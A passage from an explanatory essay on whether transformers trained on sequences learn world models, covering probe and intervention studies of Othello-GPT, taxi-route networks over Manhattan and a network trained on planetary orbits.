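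A little algebra shows why the old labels failed. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let p be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × p = 1. A linear probe that can read m and p has to find numbers a, b and c such that

am + bp + c

is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc are m = p = 1 and m = p = −1, so a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be positive. Adding them shows that c must be positive. In the two cases with a white disc, a − b + c and −a + b + c must both be negative, so c must be negative. No choice of numbers works. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply m by p, which is why it succeeded.

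Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" makes sense because a legal move needs a line of your discs with one of mine at the far end, whichever colour I am playing. The network can therefore use the same machinery for both players. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that attend only to every other move. The new labels made interventions simpler, because adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

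A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose labels that don't suit the network. Suppose a linear probe succeeds on 50 per cent of networks that represent the board, because the researcher's labels suit only half of them, and on 5 per cent of networks that don't represent it. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 in favour of a board representation. Failure has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, which is weak evidence against one.

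As Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*, high scores need checking too, because a probe may recover only what is already evident in the input. Nanda and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that always guesses each square's most common state at that point in the game. The rule was right only 61.8 per cent of the time. They could also read from the activations which discs the latest move had flipped, so the network represents more than which squares are full.

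The individual directions are also related to one another. A linear probe uses 192 of them, one for each combination of a square and a state. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) rebuilt these directions from separate descriptions of squares and states. Squares with similar descriptions tended to be close on the board. About 60 per cent of the nearest matches were neighbouring squares, well above the share in the controls. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself separates squares from states in this way.

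The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough to predict legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the late-game predictions, which suggests that the network uses both the representation and a quicker method.

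### A bag of heuristics

A programmer would work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time. As Nanda and colleagues note, a transformer with eight layers can't do that for 60 moves, because it has only eight layers in which to carry out successive steps. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues tried to find out what it does instead. Two of that team later helped to write *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which describes one of the rules they found:

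*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved.*

A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other squares lie in a straight line inward from it. D4 and E4 are centre squares, which are never empty, so the rule needs to check only B4 and C4 to know that the line has no gap as far as E4. It doesn't check any colours. Suppose that Black has just played A4:

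| What happened | B4 | C4 | D4 | E4 | F4 | The rule is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black trapped two discs along this line | white, turns black | white, turns black | black | either colour | anything | right |
| Black trapped a disc on a diagonal only | stays white | stays white | white | white | empty | wrong |

In the second case no black disc closes the line, so nothing on it flips, but the rule still pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as black. Lin and colleagues found that when this rule misfires, the network takes longer to settle on the right colours, but later layers usually correct the error because other rules outweigh the wrong one. The rule also applies only at this spot, and its neuron doesn't do the same job one row over.

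The network seems to find legal moves piecemeal too. A move is legal if an unbroken straight line of opposing discs lies between the empty square and one of the player's own discs, and an 8×8 board has 1,036 such patterns. Lin and colleagues found neurons that detect small groups of these patterns almost perfectly and together cover about three quarters of them. Their best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of independent heuristics", but they could not rule out that it also used a compact algorithm.

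Singh and colleagues then automated the search. They tried to predict each neuron's activity from at most four successive questions about the board, such as whether E2 is "mine". In one layer important for choosing legal moves, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The rest either follow more complicated rules or do something else.

They also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Away from the centre of the board, this nearly eliminated the probability of the corresponding move in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways to reach the same answer. Singh and colleagues mention one possibility, a set of "flip" circuits that Maar reported in 2025. These circuits pass on changes of ownership from move to move and don't follow such rules. "Bag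 of heuristics" therefore describes only part of the network well.

### Can local rules add up to a world model?

Lin and colleagues relied on the board probes to find their rules, so the bag of heuristics doesn't refute the world model, although people often present it that way. The A4 rule describes how to update a board. Heuristics normally let a system avoid tracking the state of its domain, but here many of them together compute that state. A pocket calculator can add, even though it too works only by local rules about a few electrical signals.

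Whether this counts as a world model depends on the definition. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, require only an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state, and Othello-GPT clearly has that. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, requires something compressed that one can use to simulate how the domain works. Othello-GPT's 25 million weights are hard to call a compressed version of a game whose rules fit into three sentences. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) credits the network with an internal model of both the board state and the rules, though the evidence is much better for the board state.

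The number of separate detectors doesn't show whether the network learned a general rule. Even a short program that loops over every square and direction checks each line separately when it runs. A transformer has to do much of this work in parallel, so it may need many detectors even if they all express one rule. The important question is whether it learned them independently. One could train a network on games in which nobody ever captures along the line from A4, and see whether it handles such a capture. It should succeed if it learned a general rule and fail if it learned independent local rules. Removing the C5 opening didn't test this, because the other games would still have included almost every kind of capture.

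Of the four claims, the probes and interventions have established readout and use for the network trained on random games. They have partly established structure, since the represented board constrains the moves much as the real one does. Editing the network's record of which discs the last move flipped also changes its predictions. The heuristics research is consistent with these results, but it shows that at least some of the updating is patchy. This limits the claim about structure and gives a reason to doubt transfer, which neither line of research has shown.

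In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two games at once, with 20 million examples of each. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards in that variant and in standard Othello. The network largely used one model of the board for both games. The directions that represent the board in standard Othello worked almost as well for editing the network's representation of the variant's board as the variant's own directions did.

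A small circuit in the middle layers tracks where the two boards differ and influences which rules the network applies. Chawla and colleagues looked at moves that were legal in only one of the games. Of the probability the network gave these moves, 48 per cent normally went to those legal in standard Othello. Steering the circuit could lower that share to 1 per cent or raise it to 68 per cent.

Another experiment trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with the names of the squares scrambled. The network's two sets of board directions, one for each game, looked unrelated at first. After a single rotation in each layer, they matched with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and random directions would reach 0.68. This makes it much less likely that the board is a by-product of particular move names. It isn't full transfer, though, because the network had trained on both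 games.

The model is weakest towards the end of the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability the random-games network gives to illegal moves, not just how often its top choice is illegal. This total rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. Nanda and colleagues' probes also became less accurate towards the end. The championship version has a more serious problem. Tests described in the next section show that it can treat the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it.

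### From Othello to ordinary text

Othello-GPT refutes the general claim that a network trained only to predict sequences can't learn to represent the situation that produced them. It doesn't show how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text. Conditions there are much less favourable, because writers leave things out, make mistakes and invent things, whereas every Othello move in the training data is legal and the moves completely determine the board.

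The amount of training data also matters. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. After training on 2 million random games, 7.6 to 16.6 per cent of the moves they predicted were illegal, compared with fewer than 0.1 per cent after the full 20 million. Even with the full data, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Models first trained on ordinary language usually did no better than models trained from scratch, and often did worse. A language model might therefore learn only rough rules of thumb about a subject that appears in just a few thousand documents, even if it has an accurate picture of more common subjects.

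*MetaOthello* contains a small example of such unevenness. One variant deletes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and its games soon stop resembling standard ones. Some long lists of moves are legal in both games but almost never occur in random play of the variant. On these lists, the network's representation of the standard board was about 99 per cent accurate, while its representation of the variant board was only 67 per cent accurate. The moves determined both boards equally well, but tracking the variant board on such lists would almost never have helped the network in training.

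Researchers also knew exactly what to look for in Othello: 64 squares, each with three possible states. Even so, they first drew the wrong conclusion about the form of the representation because of the labels they chose. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary text. A probe for the distance between two towns in kilometres might fail on a network that represents travel time, and researchers would have no rulebook to help them decide to test for travel time next.

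## A network trained on Manhattan taxi routes

Researchers can specify a street map as completely as an Othello board, so they can check a network's version of it intersection by intersection. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Two years later, another team examined the internals of one of these networks and found a nearly complete street map.

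### Good directions

Vafa and colleagues matched the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 to a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street in the graph is a one-way link from one intersection to the next and has one of eight compass directions. No two streets leave an intersection in the same direction, so a starting point and a list of directions such as "N, NW, E" determine where the taxi ends up. Each training text consists of a start, a destination, the list of directions and an end marker. It doesn't give the coordinates of any intersection or list its neighbours.

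The taxi data didn't include the turns, so the researchers generated routes in three ways. The first set contains the shortest path for each ride. The second, "noisy" set contains the shortest paths after simulated traffic has lengthened some streets at random. The third contains random walks, in which the taxi takes a random legal turn at every corner and the destination is wherever it stops. The sets contain about 3 million, 31 million and 91 million routes, respectively. The network trained on shortest paths has 89 million weights, and the other two have 1.5 billion each.

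For start and destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96 to 99 per cent of the three networks' routes were valid, and the shortest-path network found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. The most probable next turn was legal in nearly 100 per cent of cases. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 91 per cent accuracy. The early Othello research relied on the same two measurements, legal moves and probes, but added interventions.

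### Why legal moves prove so little

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the legal-move test with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. Suppose a program has no information about the board and picks each column with a probability of one seventh. If the grid has 1,000 rows, this program makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

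Longer sequences of moves reveal that the program doesn't track the game. Suppose column 3 has room for four more discs on one board and five on another, and the other columns are nearly empty. Any four moves are legal on both boards, but dropping five discs into column 3 is legal only on the second. A program that tracks the game should therefore treat that sequence differently on the two boards.

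The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this to domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from only one of them. If two histories lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa and colleagues turned each of these properties into a test.

The compression test compares pairs of routes that have equal length, reach the same intersection and have the same destination. For each pair, it samples 30 continuations from the network after one route. The pair passes if the network gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1 per cent after the other route. The score is the share of pairs that pass.

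The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. The "boundary" between the states is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, such as the five discs in column 3. Recall is the share of this boundary that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real. Because the blind Connect-4 program treats all histories alike, it would get a perfect compression score but a recall of zero, so neither test is much use without the other.

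| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but for half the states it treated two routes to the same place differently. Its compression score depends heavily on the 1 per cent threshold. In smaller runs, the score was 0.16 with a threshold of 10 per cent and 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million. But at one in a million, distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the network accepted nearly everything. The network did not pass both tests at any threshold the researchers tried.

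### A tangled map

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They sampled 6,400 pairs of start and destination and had the network produce a route for each. Their software began with the real intersections and added real streets wherever a route allowed it. It invented a street only when a route took a turn that doesn't exist, and it chose the street that kept as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The resulting map was still a tangle, with streets that run east although they are labelled north-west and streets that would have to pass over others.

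To test whether the network had a perfect map and had just made a few careless errors, the researchers changed a random turn in some valid routes, so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's, about one in five. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the network's routes. This rules out errors scattered at random, but a driver with a perfect map could also make errors that follow a pattern. If she mistakes one corner for another, she will take a turn that makes sense at the corner where she thinks she is. Somebody who reconstructed her map from her turns might then conclude that the map was wrong.

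Two of the networks also handled detours badly. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 10 per cent of turns with randomly chosen ones, the share of valid routes fell to 8 per cent for the shortest-path network and 3 per cent for the noisy one, but stayed at 100 per cent for the random-walk network. The random-walk network's share fell to 74 per cent only when they replaced three quarters of the turns, and to 51 per cent when each of those replacements was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

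MIT's announcement, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), reported that the model gave near-perfect directions without having formed "an accurate internal map of the city". The researchers reconstructed the map with the flyovers entirely from the network's output, but Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* wrongly said that it came from an analysis of the network's internal state.

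### Othello openings and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, the same as an untrained network, and 0.27 on distinction recall.

That zero is a harsh score, because a network trained on tournament games has good reason to give a legal blunder a probability below 1 per cent, and the opening may carry information about how strong the players are. The detour results are harder to explain away. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the championship network's moves with random legal ones, only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal to the end, compared with 97 per cent for the version trained on random games. The championship network seems to have learned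 how games between good players go, but much less about the board itself.

The researchers also tested eight general-purpose language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state here is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement. But when the researchers gave it two different sets of statements that allowed the same arrangements, and asked whether a further statement was possible, it often gave different answers. Its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights had the best compression score of the eight, 0.53.

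GPT-4's score of 0.21 is what we would expect from either an incoherent picture of the seating or a coherent one combined with fairly sloppy reasoning. The researchers tried five further statements for each state and counted one disagreement as a failure. A model that misjudged 16 per cent of statements, independently and at random, would agree with itself on one statement 73 per cent of the time and on all five 21 per cent of the time. All eight models are also several generations old.

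### The map inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network, which they call TaxiGPT. The network has 48 layers, and each layer's activations at each position in the text are 1,600 numbers.

The researchers first found a direction in the network's 1,600-dimensional activation space to represent each intersection. To do this, they averaged the activations over many moments when the taxi was at that intersection, then subtracted the average over all moments. To read the taxi's position on a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. In layer 18, this method identified the correct intersection at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

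The next experiment tested whether the network uses the code. Suppose a taxi at intersection X has to go east to reach its destination, while a taxi at intersection T would have to go north to reach the same place. With the taxi at X, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for X from the activations and added the direction for T. If the network uses this code to choose its turns, it should now go north. In 200 such scenes, it did so 93 per cent of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8 per cent of the time when they added the direction for a random intersection instead. They repeated the experiment for the 4,202 intersections where the street layout allows it. For 94 per cent of these, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes.

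A map has to show how places connect as well as list them. The exact set of legal turns at an intersection can be read from its code in 99.4 per cent of cases. To test whether the network also represents where each street leads, the researchers inserted the code for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection codes grew most. The code for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 per cent of streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. Probes trained to predict the next intersection from the activations were right 89.2 per cent of the time, even at intersections left out of their training.

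The evidence for streets is somewhat weaker than that for intersections. Beckmann and colleagues ran the insertion test on two smaller networks that drive better than TaxiGPT, and the correct intersection was among the top five for only 39.7 and 17.5 per cent of streets. Yet probes could read the street connections from both networks. The researchers suspect that the test is too artificial, a plausible but still hypothetical explanation, because it gives the network one past position when it normally draws on many.

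The network keeps track of the taxi by carrying its position forward. Erasing the position codes from earlier steps of a ride lowered the accuracy of reading out the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Erasing an equally large random part of the activations made no difference. This network mostly updates a recent position, whereas Othello-GPT has to work out the board from the whole list of moves.

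The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. Two directions in the activations together encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination, with a typical error of 18 degrees. Changing the encoded bearing makes the taxi drive in the new direction. When the researchers removed the compass, more than 99 per cent of turns stayed legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent. The network therefore handles legality and direction separately. The intersection code raises the probability of turns that exist, and the compass raises the probability of turns that lead towards the destination.

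### How a good map produces bad routes

The network has to fit 4,516 intersection codes into the same activations as everything else it computes, and most of the variation among the codes lies in only 244 dimensions. The codes therefore overlap, which is the superposition described in the first section. The angle between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees, whereas codes that didn't interfere at all would be 90 degrees apart.

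A wrong intersection can win much more easily when the signal for the true one is weak. If the code for the true intersection is active with a strength of 509, the level to which Beckmann and colleagues restored it in some of their repairs, a code at 48 degrees to it reads about 340 (509 times the cosine of the angle). Stray activity has to add another 169 before the wrong intersection overtakes the right one. If the true signal drops to 244, which is typical of one group of errors that led to illegal turns, the gap shrinks to 81, and stray activity on any one code is often around 50 or 60.

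The signal tends to drop when a ride has already taken at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. In rides like those in training, 0.1 per cent of moments meet both conditions. To draw their map, Vafa and colleagues had sampled starts and destinations from all over Manhattan, so the median distance between them was 32 moves, compared with 9 in the training data. On those rides, 5.4 per cent of moments meet both conditions, and 57 per cent of the illegal turns occur at these moments. Forced detours have a similar effect because they keep pushing the taxi away from its destination.

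Beckmann and colleagues also reproduced the errors deliberately. When they pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection, up to 48 per cent of the next turns became illegal, compared with at most 12 per cent after random pushes. Every illegal turn produced by the targeted pushes was legal at the intersection they had pushed towards, as if a driver had mistaken one corner for another. Clearing the stray activity from failing rides reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. Overlap between similar codes doesn't fully explain the failures, because in 29 per cent of them the true signal was so weak that the signal for an almost unrelated intersection could take over.

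Many of the network's confusions between intersections do no harm because of how the codes are arranged. Beckmann and colleagues grouped the intersections by which turns are legal, which gave 104 groups, and found that 91 per cent of codes lie closest to the average of their own group. They call this arrangement affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a place allows. If the network confuses two intersections that both allow only north and east, its next turn is still legal, and the positions it carries from earlier steps can then correct the mistake.

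The arrangement seems to form early in training. At one point in the training of a smaller network, the exact set of legal turns could be read from the network for 87 per cent of intersections, but only 9 per cent of intersections could be told apart reliably. The network apparently grouped intersections by type before it could tell individual ones apart.

The compression test, which was meant to check whether the network treats two routes to the same corner as equivalent, fares worst in the new analysis. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes. Although 94 pairs failed the test, the activations showed the correct shared corner at the end of both routes in every pair. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away, even though the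 network had placed the taxi correctly after virtually all of the routes. For this network, the test mostly measured how difficult the rest of the ride was.

In a final experiment, the researchers helped the network track the taxi's position by adding the code for its true intersection to the activations after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the share of successful detour rides from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. Since the edit gives the taxi's position but no information about streets, the network must already have contained the street knowledge that made the extra rides legal.

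But the edit that supplied the correct position at every step removed about two thirds of the illegal rides and only a quarter of the detour failures. Some detour rides fail because the network stops in the wrong place, which better position information may not fix. The edit may also be a crude way to correct the network's position. More than a quarter of detour rides still failed with the edit, so losing track of its position may not be the network's only problem.

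### What was overturned

The 2024 measurements still hold. Beckmann and colleagues reran the compression test with the original code and got nearly the same score, 0.524. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world model only in terms of output: a network recovers the street map if it can produce all the valid routes and no others. The random-walk network still fails by that definition.

For this one network, the new study overturned the inference from bad routes to a bad internal map. Its map of Manhattan is very accurate, and the network produces impossible routes because it sometimes applies the map to the wrong corner. Vafa and colleagues had written that the network's "underlying world model is incoherent" and attributed the trouble with detours to faulty world models. Output alone could not distinguish these explanations, a general problem that a later section discusses. MIT's statement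 that the model lacked an accurate internal map is wrong for the random-walk network. Quanta Magazine's description of today's systems as "bags of heuristics" relied on the taxi study, so it loses some support too.

The verdict on the other two networks largely survives. Beckmann and colleagues applied their measurements to all three:

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
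|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections read correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection readable by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The 12.7 per cent figure is far below the 91 per cent probe accuracy that Vafa and colleagues reported for the same shortest-path network, mostly because the two figures measure different things. The 2024 figure is the share of all moments at which the probe named the right intersection. The 2026 figure is the share of intersections that pass a 90 per cent mark, so an intersection that can be read 85 per cent of the time counts as a failure.

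The methods of reading the activations also differ. A trained probe can learn to ignore unrelated information in the activations, while the newer method only compares them with an average for each intersection. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe identified the correct intersection 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for the method using averages. On the random-walk network, both methods scored above 98 per cent.

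The shortest-path network does carry information about where the taxi is, but it seems to lack a clean code for each place that it uses consistently. When the researchers edited the taxi's position, the probe's directions succeeded 20.5 per cent of the time, against 35.5 per cent for the averages, so the high probe score is mainly evidence that the position can be read out from the network. The network does have a working representation of direction, which may be enough, together with tendencies learned from efficient routes, to find the shortest path 97 per cent of the time. Nobody has yet shown in detail how it does this.

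The noisy-path network is as large as the random-walk network and processed more text in training, about 8.4 billion tokens compared with 4.7 billion, so size and amount of training alone don't explain the difference between the networks. The kind of route probably matters most. An efficient route never shows what happens after a wrong turn, and a network trained only on efficient routes gains little from representing streets that none of them use. A random walk eventually goes everywhere. The two versions of Othello-GPT differ in the same way, since random games visit positions that good players avoid.

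This also makes the compression and detour tests rather hard for the shortest-path network, because they put it on wandering routes unlike any in its training. This problem affects the measurements in the table less. To read positions, Beckmann and colleagues used rides of the kind each network had trained on, and the shortest-path network still did badly.

The study doesn't cover the championship Othello network or the seating puzzles. Either might contain a better model than its compression score suggests, but the shortest-path result shows that we can't assume so.

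Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In a March seminar, *Testing AI's Implicit World Models*, six months before the new study, Vafa (2026) presented three notions of an implicit world model, ranging from formal definitions to behavioural criteria. The motivation was that success on benchmarks often fails to predict how a model behaves in real use. Someone with that concern could accept every finding about TaxiGPT's internals and still not trust it to navigate.

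### Having a map and using it reliably

A network can have a world model and still use it unreliably. A heating controller might contain the correct equation for how a room gains and loses heat, but sometimes heat a room that is already warm because the wire to its thermometer is loose. Most engineers would say that it has a good model of the room and a bad connection, and they would fix the wire without changing the equation. By the same reasoning, TaxiGPT has a world model. Its position code meets the readout and use claims from the first section, and its knowledge of streets mostly meets the claim about structure. It does worse on transfer, because it has trouble with long rides and detours even though they differ only slightly from the training task.

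Beckmann and colleagues would replace the yes-or-no question with one about how well a network does each part of what they call world modelling: representing places, tracking its position, identifying possible moves and choosing among them. This is more informative, but it doesn't give the short answer most people want.

The two faults call for different remedies. A network with a wrong map needs to learn more about the streets, while one that loses its place might need only practice on long rides, which Beckmann and colleagues suggest as an improvement to the training data.

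In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) had already trained smaller networks on the same random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. When three quarters of the turns were replaced at random, 85 per cent of the routes were valid, compared with 74 per cent for Vafa and colleagues' larger network. The share rose to 95 per cent when they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next turn. This extra training rewards the network for keeping a compact summary of the ride so far.

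These networks drive better than TaxiGPT, though their maps are not noticeably better. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read at least 99.6 per cent of intersections in all three networks. The networks differ in how often they lose the taxi's position on difficult rides, which happens on 1.5 per cent of steps for TaxiGPT, 0.6 per cent for the smaller network, and 0.2 per cent for the one with the extra training objective. Teoh and colleagues had reported compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71 for the two smaller networks. With the original code, Beckmann and colleagues measured only 0.52 and 0.56, about the same as for TaxiGPT, so compression scores alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

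## Networks trained on planetary orbits

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move along ellipses, which let him predict their positions in the sky. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also covered cannonballs and tides. The two accounts predict planetary positions about equally well. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, who had led the taxi study, and three colleagues at Harvard and MIT asked whether a network that has learned to predict orbits is more like Kepler or Newton. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says Newton's advantage was "ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks".

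The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system has up to ten planets and a star with between half and five times the Sun's mass. The network reads the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months and predicts the next ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

That number slightly overstates the network's skill, because a planet often moves only a short way between observations. A rule that repeats each planet's last position has about 99.8 per cent less squared error than always guessing the orbit's average position. The network still predicts orbits well, with a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps.

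### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested the network with an "inductive bias probe". They trained it a little further on a new task and examined how it generalised, whereas the probes in earlier sections read activations. With only a few examples, a learner has to rely on its inductive bias, so a network that has learned to represent orbits in Newton's terms should generalise in those terms.

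Researchers at MIT illustrate the simplest case with a frog on a row of lily pads, say five. The frog starts at the left end and at each step moves right, moves left or stays. The network has learned to predict these steps. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and train a copy of the network further (fine-tune it) on 100 sequences of steps, each with the label of the pad where the frog ends up. Then they check which labels the copy gives to other sequences. They repeat the procedure with new random labels, 100 times in all.

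The sequences "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end on the second pad. If the copy has learned that the first one gets a 1, it should give the second one a 1 too, provided that it generalises by position. Write s(x) for the true state after the sequence x, and f(x) for the label that the fine-tuned copy gives it. The two scores, averaged over all the copies, are

same-state score = P( f(x) = f(x′), given s(x) = s(x′) )

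different-state score = 1 − P( f(x) = f(x′), given s(x) ≠ s(x′) )

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get. A copy that labels everything 1 scores perfectly on the first formula and zero on the second, so one needs both, as with the compression and distinction tests for the taxi networks. The networks did well with two or three pads. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its most probable next call was always legal.

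An orbit's state consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and velocities), so two states are almost never exactly equal. The researchers therefore compared distances between predictions. They invented quantities that are weighted sums of the numbers in the state and fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on 100 examples each. If a predictor with direct access to the true state gives two orbits similar values, the network should too. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

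### A new law of gravity for every sample

The best-known test in the study concerns force. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems, plus two moments from each of 1,000 test systems, and had it predict the force at other moments in the test systems.

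To find out what law these predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include distance. As a check, the researchers gave the same task to a very simple predictor that looks up the two most similar true states and copies from them. Its predictions yielded Newton's law all five times.

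Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A simpler explanation is that the predictions were inaccurate and the software fitted a formula to the errors, which differ from sample to sample. Either way, the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but the formulas are not good evidence that the network contains five laws.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so the path alone may not be enough to work out the force. The two known moments from each test system help because the masses stay the same and only the distance changes. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also yielded a meaningless formula.

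The way the simulation worked is a harder problem for the Newtonian interpretation. Its planets don't attract one another, and the software calculated their paths with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network could therefore predict every path in the data perfectly by continuing ellipses, so its training didn't reward it for representing a force.

### Othello again, and three chatbots

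The same study applied the probe to a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 on the probe for identical boards and 0.62 for different ones. A transformer with random starting weights scored higher on both after the same fine-tuning (0.71 and 0.84), so by this measure learning Othello had made the network worse.

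Part of the reason is that the network tended to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike. The different-state score was 0.46 for pairs of such boards and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differ. The taxi network similarly tended to treat intersections that allow the same turns as alike.

This is consistent with the interventions on Othello-GPT, which showed that a network uses the board to predict moves. The inductive bias probe tests whether the network also draws on the board when it learns a new task. The test was narrow, because all its inputs came from 210 orderings of the same ten-move opening and the labels were arbitrary. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on questions about real features of the board, its Othello training helped a lot. It could tell which colour had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the network that started from random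 weights. That is decent evidence of some transfer, which the earlier Othello experiments didn't provide, so MIT's summary that such models "do badly" at inferring the arrangement of the pieces is too sweeping.

An appendix describes a small experiment with three general-purpose language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave the models 450 positions of a planet and a number for ten of them, and asked for the other 440 numbers. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. A model could find the missing numbers by noticing that each number times the squared distance gives the same result. Most of the answers were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to them was Newton's law.

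These models could all state Newton's law if asked, so the experiment shows that they failed to recognise where it applies. It used only five systems and no fine-tuning, and the models are now more than a year old, so I put very little weight on it.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* nevertheless carried the headline "AI Models Are Not Ready to Make Scientific Discoveries". The article itself was more careful, noting that the main network is about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models. Vafa also told MIT that the study tested only whether networks have made the leap so far, not whether they can.

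### An ellipse instead of a force

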